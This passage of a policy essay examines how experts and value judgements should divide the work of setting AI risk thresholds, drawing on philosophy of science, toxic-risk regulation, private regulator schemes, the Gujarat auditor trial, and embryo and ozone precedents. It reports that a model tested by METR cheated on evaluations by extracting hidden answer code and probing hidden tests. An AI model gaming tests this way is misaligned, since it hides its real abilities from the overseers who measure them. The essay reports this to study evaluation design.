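The division between p and the ratio of losses is essentially Jeffrey's reply to Rudner. Rudner assumed that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and Jeffrey answered that they should instead give everyone else the probabilities. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs to be surer of this than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey. Whether a scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, one of them gets the wrong advice, whereas a probability lets each make their own decision.

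Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3 percent, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He conceded that his own view faced serious and possibly fatal difficulties, but said that they wouldn't rescue Rudner's.

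In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Heather Douglas agrees with Rudner and finds value judgements even earlier in the process. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats dioxin for two years, then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Three other groups re-examined the slides over the next fourteen years and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Anyone who classifies a doubtful slide risks either missing tumours, which makes dioxin look safer than it is and may leave regulation too weak, or seeing tumours that aren't there, which may make regulation too strict. An industry-sponsored review of the slides in the 1990s led to weaker water-quality standards in Maine.

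Douglas concludes that scientists can't avoid values by reporting only data, since producing the data already requires judgements. She also doesn't think attaching an estimate of uncertainty is enough, because that only moves the judgement back a level, where outsiders will find it harder to see. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele agrees with Rudner's conclusion about policy advice, though she thinks critics were right to fault his original argument.

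The same problem came up in June 2026, when METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on programming tasks. This is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. But METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

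METR had to decide what to do with those attempts, and its estimate varied enormously:

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

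According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

Which figure matters depends on what people want to know. A company that wants its software written properly should count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about models that break rules might take successful cheating as evidence of a dangerous ability, although stealing the answer to a long task doesn't show that Sol could have done the task. This supports Jeffrey's point that one verdict can't serve every user. It also supports Douglas, because METR had to define "cheating" and decide how to score it before it could produce any of the three figures.

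METR published all three figures, which seems the best practical version of Jeffrey's advice. Experts can show how their result changes with each disputed choice, so readers can see which choice matters. But they can't do this for every choice, because ten decisions with two options each would produce 1,024 versions of the result, and somebody would have to pick the few worth printing.

METR also went beyond its measurements. It said that none of the figures was robust, but it used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly better at software and research than the best existing models, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. These conclusions may well have been right, but METR made the kind of judgement Rudner described when it decided that the evidence was strong enough. It gave no probability that readers could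 compare with their own threshold.

### Policy choices presented as science

METR's choices were at least visible, whereas Wendy Wagner (1995) argues in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* that government agencies often hide theirs. Her example is a regulator who wants to know what concentration of formaldehyde in drinking water gives people a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. The regulator has to answer a series of smaller questions, and science can settle only some of them.

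When laboratory animals given large doses develop tumours, the regulator must first decide whether to count all the tumours or only the malignant ones. There is little scientific basis for that choice. The experiment then shows how many tumours the large doses cause. To estimate the effect of small doses, the regulator must choose a mathematical curve, and several are scientifically plausible. For the sweetener saccharin, estimates ranged from one death per billion people exposed to 1,200 cancer cases per million, depending on the curve. The regulator must also guess how sensitive people are compared with animals. Many regulators have assumed that people are a hundred times more sensitive, but they chose that figure out of caution rather than measuring it.

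The final standard looks like a scientific finding, although several policy choices went into it. Wagner calls this the "science charade", in which agencies exaggerate the role of science to avoid accountability for those choices. Some officials do this deliberately and others without realising. She blames their incentives, because an agency that attributes its decision to science may face less trouble from politicians, interest groups and courts.

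Wagner thinks the charade also slows agencies down, because experts debate questions that no evidence can settle. By 1987 American agencies had issued less than 15 percent of the standards they needed under laws that required them to follow the science. When Congress told them to require the best available technology instead, they issued about three times as many standards in the same time. The two kinds of law also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the charade caused the delay. In *The Reverse Science Charade*, James Conrad (2003) called her thesis "fundamentally correct in many cases".

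A vague statute makes the charade easier. The Center for Progressive Reform's *If Not Science, Then What* warns that legal tests like "unreasonable risk" encourage officials to claim that "the science made me do it". The phrase "acceptably low" would have the same effect in an AI statute. An agency could say that its experts had found a model's risk acceptable, and few outsiders would notice that the experts had chosen the threshold as well as measured the risk.

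Wagner would require agencies to say which parts of a decision are science and which are policy, and have courts check whether the line is accurate. An AI agency could follow this rule by publishing its definition of catastrophe, its baseline and its threshold separately from its test results. The rule would work well for large, visible choices like the curve for saccharin, but less well for hundreds of small ones like the classification of doubtful liver slides, because the people who make them may not notice they are making a choice.

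### How far apart the experts are

Even if every choice were public, a legislature would need a value for p, and experts on AI disagree widely about the danger. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests, put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged.

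These forecasts were about AI as a whole and not about one model, but they show how the effect of a threshold could depend on whose forecast is used. A limit of 1 percent would forbid release if an agency used the experts' figure or the average of the two, about 1.7 percent, but would allow it if the agency used the superforecasters' figure. A legislature could tell the agency to follow the average, the most worried group or the group with the best record. Choosing among these is a further decision, which the experts can hardly make for themselves.

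Timing is just as uncertain. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For machines being able to fully take over every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2116, 69 years later, though the two achievements are nearly the same. Between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

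Both studies predate today's models, so the forecasts may well have changed. The effect of wording is a more lasting problem. If rephrasing a question can change an expert forecast by decades, whoever writes an agency's questions has a lot of influence over the answers.

### Returning the choice to the public

Weinberg thought experts had an especially important duty in such disputes to make clear where science ends, but he noticed that they were often reluctant to do it. In a bitter argument over low-level radiation, neither side was quite willing to admit that science couldn't settle the question. He thought public hearings with cross-examination could force scientists to be more honest, although he noted a lawyer's objection that the public's representatives usually know less than the company's. He also believed open debate had made American reactors safer. Until shortly before he wrote,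 comparable Soviet reactors, which faced no such debate, had lacked the containment shells that American ones had.

Opinion polls are the cheapest way to consult the public about AI, and they show support for testing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed 1,601 adults in California and found that majorities put safety ahead of innovation. Respondents wanted the government to require companies to test their most advanced systems and explain in detail how they would prevent harm. In a Carnegie survey from spring 2026, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

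A June 2026 national poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI, 2026) asked about tests by the government's own experts. The question first told people that the federal government had been working with major AI companies to let these experts test the most advanced models before release. It added that the tests would focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Hearing that list may well have made people keener on testing. The Carnegie survey concerns what companies must do, so its results can't show whether Californians would prefer government testers.

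Support for testing doesn't show how much risk people would accept once the results are in. A pollster could ask people how many safe models they would hold back to stop one dangerous one, but most would answer within seconds about a tradeoff they had never considered.

A citizens' assembly gives people more time to consider a question. Organisers choose members by lot so that they roughly resemble the population, and the members hear evidence and discuss it before they vote. In 2016 and 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent several weekends considering the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended changing it. About two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. Abortion law, like a risk threshold, depends on values that experts have no special authority to settle, so the case suggests that ordinary people can handle such a question. But it is only one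 case, and abortion was far more familiar to the members than the statistics of rare disasters would be.

An assembly on AI could hear from experts about a model's benefits and dangers, then choose the ratio of B to L. But whoever picks the experts and writes the briefing could influence the result, much as a pollster does. A vote of 55 to 44 could also easily have gone the other way if the lottery had drawn different people. An assembly therefore seems better suited to advising a legislature than to replacing it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions a related proposal to consult panels of different stakeholders. These panels would bring in more expertise, but their members could bargain for their own organisations.

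A legislature could make the choice binding by writing a risk ceiling into the statute. Regulators of toxic chemicals have sometimes used one, such as the goal that a substance harm no more than one person in a million. Wagner treats that figure as an openly stated policy choice, so citizens can at least see it and object to it. An AI law might prohibit any release that adds more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000 people.

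The legislature should say whether the ceiling applies to each model or to all models together. If developers released 20 models a year and each just met the limit, the combined risk from one year's releases would be about 1 in 5,000. Developers would also prefer whichever estimation method gave the lowest figure, and the saccharin case shows how much estimates can differ. The law could require developers to report the whole range of plausible estimates and compare the highest with the ceiling. That would stop some safe models, and the legislature would have to decide whether it was worth it.

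Weinberg described one way to make the exact ceiling matter less. American regulators and their critics had argued over whether 170 millirems a year was a safe dose for people living near a nuclear plant, and science couldn't settle it. Engineers then built reactors that emitted a hundredth of that or less, and regulators began lowering the limit to match. Scientists could agree much more easily that a dose so close to zero was safe. AI developers could try the same with the biology model. If they removed its knowledge of pathogens so thoroughly that experts put the risk far below any ceiling under discussion, people who disagreed about the ceiling could still agree to release the model.

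## Who should the experts be, and who checks them?

A developer may well be right that its biology model's risk is far below every proposed ceiling. But outsiders have little reason to believe this if the only people who have tested the model work for the company and perhaps own shares in it. So a legislature that relies on technical judgement has to choose whose judgement counts and who can check it.

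The five main candidates for the expert role are the developer's own staff, a public agency, a standards body (whose committees write technical standards), a scientific panel that advises governments, and private verifiers that the state licenses. Each has at least one serious weakness.

| | Knowledge of frontier models | Access to them | Independence from developers | Answerability to the public |
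|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Best | Complete | None | Only through the company's legal duties |
| Public agency | Depends on pay and funding | Whatever the law grants | Fairly good, but open to lobbying | Strongest |
| Standards body | Good, mostly borrowed from industry | Little or none | Weak if industry staff write the standards | Weak |
| Scientific panel | Broad, but often second-hand | Usually little | Good if members have no financial stake | Indirect, since politicians may ignore it |
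| Licensed private verifier | Good if it can hire from industry | By contract or by law | Poor if the developer chooses and pays it | Indirect, through the licence |

### Staff, officials and committees

The developer's staff will do most of the testing under any arrangement, because they know the model best and work with it every day. The other four matter mainly as checks on them.

A public agency seems a natural check on the experts, because elected politicians can replace its head, courts can review its decisions, and a statute can let its staff examine a model without the developer's consent. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) argues against using one in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He expects officials to defer to developers, who know more than they do. He also expects pressure from professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine,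 which could lobby a single regulator to require licensed humans to review AI output in their fields. And he doubts that Congress would pay for the agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security has outdated computers and too little money, even though the American export controls it enforces on AI chips have often had support from both parties.

The point about professions is a stronger argument against a broad mandate than against a public body. An agency that could only test whether models help novices make pathogens could do nothing for lawyers worried about AI. Funding is a harder problem, though a legislature could charge developers a fee. Hiring may be easier than critics assume, since Ball concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes, both government bodies, have by most accounts hired capable staff.

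Standards bodies have a long record with physical hazards. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives the example of steam boilers, which used to explode on American riverboats. In 1836 a private body, the Franklin Institute, produced standards for building and maintaining them. Everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, so engineers could settle the details without consulting the public.

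Hadfield and Clark think this fails when a standard contains a disputed value. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published a technical report on bias in AI that includes statistical measures of it. Elsewhere in the economy, specialised regulators, judges and juries decide what counts as discrimination, and they treat statistics as one kind of evidence. Hadfield and Clark also paid about $2,500 for all 14 of the AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022, under a licence that forbade them to share the documents. A citizen would have to pay to read one of these standards before objecting to it.

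So a standards body could reasonably specify how to isolate a test network, but it shouldn't decide how much epidemic risk is acceptable. It writes standards but doesn't inspect models, so someone else has to check whether developers follow them.

Scientific panels are better suited to answering general questions than to testing particular models. Jefferson Public Radio reports that in 2026 California's governor assembled a group of experts to advise on whether evaluators should work inside the most advanced developers, and on what makes an AI audit adequate. The group can answer both questions without testing a model, but a panel of professors who meet a few times a year could hardly test 20 new releases.

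### A market in regulators

Hadfield and Clark want private organisations to do the detailed work under public control. Both had ties to the industry when they wrote. Hadfield advised OpenAI, and Clark is a founder of Anthropic. They disclose this, and their proposal would bind both companies, but these ties are still relevant to their claim that government can't do the job itself.

They illustrate the scheme with self-driving cars. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and private regulators, which may be companies or charities, design ways of achieving it. One might require carmakers to hand over data from their vehicles and use machine learning to spot driving that tends to end in a crash. Another might write ordinary rules and send inspectors. The government licenses regulators that can show their methods achieve the outcome.

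Every carmaker must then hire a licensed regulator. It can choose which one and switch later, but it must obey its current regulator, which may have the power to fine it. The government monitors the results. If cars under one regulator crash too often, the government can suspend, revoke or attach conditions to that regulator's licence.

Private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because all of them must achieve the same outcome to keep their licences. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will draw money and engineers into inventing better ways to regulate, which they think the public sector is bad at. This arrangement fits the middle position's division of labour quite well.

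The scheme depends on the government being able to measure the outcome. Car crashes are common enough that the government could spot a lax regulator from the crash figures within a year or two. Epidemics caused by AI models are too rare for this, so a government that relied on the figures would discover a bad regulator only after a disaster. To find out sooner, it would have to test some of the models itself, which would require the experts that the market was meant to supply.

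Frontier AI also has too few companies for a regulatory market. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government might have to watch only 5 or 10 private regulators instead of 1,000 firms, which would greatly reduce its work in banking or hiring software. With five frontier developers, the government would have at least as many regulators to watch as companies. Hadfield and Clark admit that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies made a particular kind of AI, since each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. They don't claim that regulatory markets suit every kind of AI.

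Governments may also fail to oversee private regulators properly. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. They also cite the underfunded American oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. But they also fear that politicians might start dictating methods after a well-publicised accident, and that companies would then stop taking their private regulator seriously.

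### Ball's voluntary version

Ball takes much of his scheme from Hadfield and Clark but makes participation optional. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer could apply to one of them for a certificate and would then face an audit every year.

In return, the developer would get a safe harbour from tort law, so people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model could not sue the developer. Ball argues that nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its lines, and that intelligence has even more uses than a telephone. He imagines a world of apes in which somebody finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence, and sells it. If the seller had to pay for everything that customers later did with their intelligence, he says, the business would not last long.

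A developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. The protection would never cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. Ball's example is a model that escapes from the company's secure environment and harms outsiders. A certificate would therefore probably not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit by Hugging Face over the break-in of July 2026.

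When developers can choose their certifier, they may all choose the most lenient. To guard against this, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of a negligent private body, and all of the body's clients would then lose their protection from lawsuits at once. Suppose companies A and B both use a body known to be lenient. B's model causes a major harm that the body should have prevented, the commission revokes the licence, and A can now be sued too. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid a lax certifier and its reckless clients.

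Ball calls this an intentionally blunt instrument, meant to ensure that the commission uses it only for serious misconduct. But with so few frontier developers, it may be too blunt to use at all. If one body had certified three of the five developers, revoking its licence would immediately expose most of the industry to lawsuits, and a commission under political pressure might decide not to revoke it.

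Ball's safe harbour would also limit victims' ability to sue certified developers. Developers already have too little to lose from a catastrophe, and this protection would leave them with even less. The public gains only if certified developers take more care than the fear of lawsuits would have made them take. Ball suggests a variant in which protection stops above some level of harm, perhaps $500 million of property damage. This seems better for the most serious risks, although companies would find it less attractive.

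A greater difficulty for the middle position is who sets the standard. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government chooses the outcome before anyone gets a licence. Ball's commission has no broad power to make rules, and he expects legislators to set numerical targets only later, as data on harms accumulates. Until then, private bodies would decide how much risk is acceptable. Since joining is optional, a developer that disliked every available standard could stay out and risk being sued.

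### Making carelessness expensive

Both schemes assume that private regulators will have an incentive to do their job well. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to find out when this is true. In the model, a regulator first decides whether to pay for good detection of unsafe development. AI companies see this decision, then choose between developing safely and cutting corners, which is faster. Some companies are always safe, some never are, and the ones that matter most are safe only when the regulator has paid for good detection.

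In the authors' main example, being careful costs the regulator 1 unit per company. A careful regulator catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time and a lax one never does. The government has 1.2 units per company to spend on encouragement. With companies that behave only when watched, the regulator ends up with the following:

| How the government pays | Careful regulator | Lax regulator |
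|---|---|---|
| Flat fee to every regulator | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Fee that a regulator loses if it misses unsafe behaviour | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat fee fails because a lax regulator collects it too and saves the cost of detection. A bounty, which the government pays only for results, fails because a careful regulator deters companies from cutting corners and then has nobody to catch. The regulator stops spending on detection, and the companies go back to cutting corners. Only the last scheme, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant" incentive, makes being careful the better choice for the regulator.

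The fee has to be large enough. If r is a regulator's profit before the government pays it anything, and p is its chance of catching an unsafe company, carefulness pays when

fee > (r of the lax regulator − r of the careful one) ÷ (1 − p² of the lax one).

The p is squared because companies in the model compete in pairs, and a regulator keeps its fee only if it catches both. With the figures above, the fee must exceed 1. If a lax regulator still caught half of the unsafe companies, the fee would have to exceed 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33, because the regulator would be less likely to lose its fee for being lax.

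The vigilant scheme breaks down when companies cut corners regardless of who regulates them. A careful regulator then has a 36 percent chance of catching both companies, so its expected payoff is 1.2 × 0.36 − 1, a loss of about 0.57, and it gives up. Bova and colleagues see this as partly an advantage, because in their model it happens mostly where the danger is low and speed is valuable, so regulation declines where society can do without it. A government agency with the same detection rate would deter more dangerous behaviour but would also keep slowing harmless projects. They therefore prefer the market when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is.

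Their own results weaken that preference for something like the biology model. They find that once the harm to outsiders is large enough, over-regulation, the main objection to the agency, stops being an important concern. However, they assume an agency would be as good at detection as a private regulator, which Ball would dispute.

The model has 50 companies and 50 regulators, who learn by imitating whoever is doing well, so it doesn't describe five developers and a few verifiers very closely. The paper discusses collusion and capture but leaves them out of the mathematics. The fee and Ball's threat to revoke licences also work only if the government can discover for itself what a private regulator missed.

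### "We want them to let us back in"

Most evaluators today have contracts with the companies whose models they test. An evaluator that delivers bad news may not get another contract, and a reputation for leniency attracts customers. This can affect reports even when nobody offers a bribe, because an evaluator can leave out a doubtful finding or soften a sentence and still believe it has been fair.

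Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new state laws on AI evaluators, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had been telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand, and she didn't name anyone or describe a report that someone had toned down, but we would expect such caution from people whose work depends on being invited.

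More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators made similar complaints in a public letter in 2026. They urged developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control over their reports and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also wanted each developer to admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as its own safety employees. With several groups at work, a developer would gain less by dropping one that criticised it.

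Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the present arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 crash, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool that funds the evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, which is mildly encouraging because a pool would give it less influence over its evaluators.

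Making audits compulsory would not remove the conflict. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. A developer with that attitude would look for the cheapest evaluator the law allows. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had done much the same for years before four economists persuaded the regulator to try a different approach.

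### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times and measure the pollution. The rules contain sensible safeguards. For instance, no audit firm may serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

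In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that the safeguards weren't working. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the readings. The economists sent independent engineers to measure suspended particles at the same chimneys. The engineers found 59 percent of readings above the legal limit, compared with the 7 percent the auditors had reported. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously clean.

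The two-year trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, carried on as before. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

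Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. So the improvement came from auditors no longer losing business for telling the truth, not from hiring more honest people.

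The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The proportion of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, whom the regulator punishes most severely.

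The trial tested these changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on each other, so random assignment without re-checks, or a common pool without random assignment, might achieve far less. If a factory can still choose its auditor, for example, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, no matter who pays them. Siegel-Singh's pool would therefore probably need a rule that stops developers from choosing their evaluators.

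### From chimneys to AI models

The finding about incentives seems likely to apply to AI evaluators, because they have the same reason to please their clients as Gujarat's auditors had. But Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and several features of the trial would be hard to copy.

The re-checks worked because the engineers could measure the same gas in the same chimney with the same kind of equipment and compare the two readings. Few AI tests are as well established. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating, and two honest laboratories could easily differ as much. If their pay depended on agreement, they would learn to copy each other's methods. A legislature would first need an agreed test. Re-checkers could then find out whether an evaluator had run it and reported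 the result faithfully. That is a narrower check, but it is the one most of Gujarat's auditors were failing.

Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms were working at the plants in the trial, and more volunteered for the new system than the researchers needed. Frontier AI has far fewer qualified evaluators, and O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues note that a proper evaluation may need expertise in fields such as privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. If only two groups in a country can run a serious test of biological risks, choosing between them at random won't stop a developer from getting to know both.

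Many people with the necessary skills learned them at AI developers, and some will still own shares in those companies. Ball suggests requiring a verifier's staff to sell these shares, keeping recent industry employees off its board, or capping the proportion of staff who come from industry. All three would make verifiers more independent, but a strict cap would also worsen the shortage of qualified staff.

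Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle for AI than it was in Gujarat. An auditor who measures a dye factory's waste water learns little that a rival could use, but an evaluator with deep access to a frontier model might see its training methods, and a careless one could help a thief copy the model. Random assignment would give access to people the developer had not chosen to trust, and every re-check would give it to more. Ball adds that companies fear an aggressive regulator might use what they disclose against them. He thinks they would share more with a neutral private body, and cites the Frontier Model Forum, through which developers have begun to share safety information.

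These are good reasons to vet evaluators and make them work on the developer's own computers, so that the model stays there, but weaker reasons to keep evaluators out. Developers already give some employees the access that the 200 signatories asked for, and a vetted outsider isn't obviously a greater risk than a vetted employee, who may leave for a competitor. After the break-ins of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies committed to evaluations by independent outsiders, so they evidently think the risks are manageable.

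A chief executive's commitment can lapse, however, and evaluators would then depend on being invited again. A statute could give them a right of entry. It would also have to attach a penalty to a bad result, since Gujarat's plants cleaned up only because they feared penalties. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them. The regulator was also unusually willing to work with researchers. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that it approved the changes under study and had people on the research team.

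Having so few frontier developers makes a competitive market difficult, but it would also make re-checking fairly cheap. If five developers released four models each a year, an agency that repeated one evaluation in five, as the engineers did in Gujarat, would repeat four of the twenty. Private verifiers could carry out the original evaluations, knowing that the agency might repeat any of them. The agency would need a small, well-paid team good enough to catch a skilled verifier's mistakes, and a budget that survived a change of government. It could share its results, as Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to do, so that others could judge its work, though it would have to withhold any details that might help somebody make a pathogen.

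## How has this division of labour worked for other technologies?

The Gujarat trial concerned auditors, who are only one part of the middle position. Four cases from other fields show how some of the other parts have worked. These cases can't establish a general pattern, and they are well known partly because they went unusually well or badly.

| Case | Part of the proposal | Who set the rule | Who judged |
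|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo research in Britain | Fixed prohibition | Parliament | A licensing authority with a lay majority |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Ban with exemptions | The countries in the treaty | An expert panel advised, and the countries voted |
| Workplace safety in Britain | General duty | Parliament | Employers first, then inspectors and courts |
| The Boeing 737 MAX | Judgement delegated to the regulated company | Congress and the US aviation regulator | Largely Boeing's own staff |

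### Fourteen days

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. The treatment left spare embryos in laboratories, and no law covered what scientists could do with them. The government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock for advice. In 1984 most of its 16 members recommended allowing research on an embryo for up to 14 days after fertilisation, while three opposed all such research.

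At about 14 days a faint line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form. After that an embryo can rarely split into twins, so many people see the streak as the start of an individual. At 14 days the embryo has no nerve cells and can't feel pain. BioEdge (2026) quotes Warnock as saying that the number of days might have been slightly different, but that a workable law demanded "a degree of invariability". She also pointed out that "everyone can count up to 14".

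Parliament took six years to act. Veitch writes in *U.K. Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo* that ministers left the main choice to its members, offering them either research under strict limits or what amounted to a ban. In 1990 the House of Commons chose research by 364 votes to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first, and no licence can authorise it.

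Below the limit, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses each project. It must be satisfied that the research needs human embryos and serves a purpose listed in the law, such as understanding miscarriage. Britain doesn't leave even these individual decisions entirely to technical experts. Doctors and embryo scientists hold fewer than half the authority's seats, and Baroness Deech, who once chaired it, recalled in Parliament that its members had included "a bishop, a rabbi and an actress" (Hansard, 2026).

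No British laboratory is publicly known to have broken the 14-day limit on embryo research. Appleby and Bredenoord (2018), in *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, call the rule a "shining example" of science policy. But for its first 26 years it was very easy to obey, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for close to 14 days. Two papers in early 2016 first raised the possibility of going further, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*. So the rule has restricted scientists for only about ten years.

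Now that the 14-day limit does restrict researchers, the regulator itself, the HFEA, has recommended extending it because later research could provide valuable information. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the HFEA announced the 28-day proposal at a conference in 2024. The HFEA can't make the change because Parliament wrote the limit into the Act. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government had no time for reform in the current session but was considering its options. Deech suggested letting ministers extend the limit through a statutory instrument, which Parliament can approve without passing a new Act. That would be faster, but members would have less opportunity to debate or amend the change.

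Meanwhile, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, has been reviewing the 14-day rule. Its *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026) announced a plan to bring together more than 100 members of the public. The council's report is expected in autumn 2026, according to HFEA minutes (2026). In early December, the council's *Public dialogue* presented three possible futures for the rule and recommended none of them.

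The 14-day limit has also stayed in place when the law around it changed. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos purely for research, but the new law keeps the limit, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026).

New techniques threaten the rule more than disobedience does. Scientists can now grow stem cells into structures that resemble early embryos. Moran (2024) reported in *UK bioethics council seeks updated regulations for embryo models* that no British statute governs these models. Parliament's prohibition applies to embryos, so a laboratory can study something increasingly like an embryo without being subject to it.

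Licensing has been less predictable than the 14-day limit. In the Lords debate, the fertility specialist Lord Winston said that inspectors had once called his research laboratory the best they had ever visited, and that different inspectors gave it a terrible review a year later, though he had changed nothing the first team praised. This is one laboratory, and he has a grievance, but nobody could have had the same argument about whether an embryo was 14 days old. The regulator also has no moderate punishment available. According to HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for the same debate, it can suspend or remove a licence but can't impose a fine. The HFEA's complaint is about fertility clinics, where a closure also hurts patients.

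### A ban with a way out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The best known are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. At first the treaty required only a 50 percent cut in the main CFCs. As the evidence grew, its members tightened the schedule, requiring developed countries to stop producing and importing CFCs by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010.

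The treaty's members could tighten it quickly because they can bring forward the deadline for a listed chemical by a vote that binds all of them, without each parliament ratifying the change. Adding a new chemical still requires ratification. British embryo law has no similarly quick way to change its 14-day limit.

Some uses of CFCs were hard to give up at once. In 1992 the members agreed that a use was essential only if it was "necessary for the health, safety or is critical for the functioning of society" and had no technically and economically feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, a country could produce more of the chemical only if it had taken all economically feasible steps to reduce emissions, and if recycled stocks could not meet the need.

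A government that wanted an exemption nominated the use and the number of tonnes. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel used committees of specialists to check whether substitutes existed, then recommended an answer. All the member governments then decided together.

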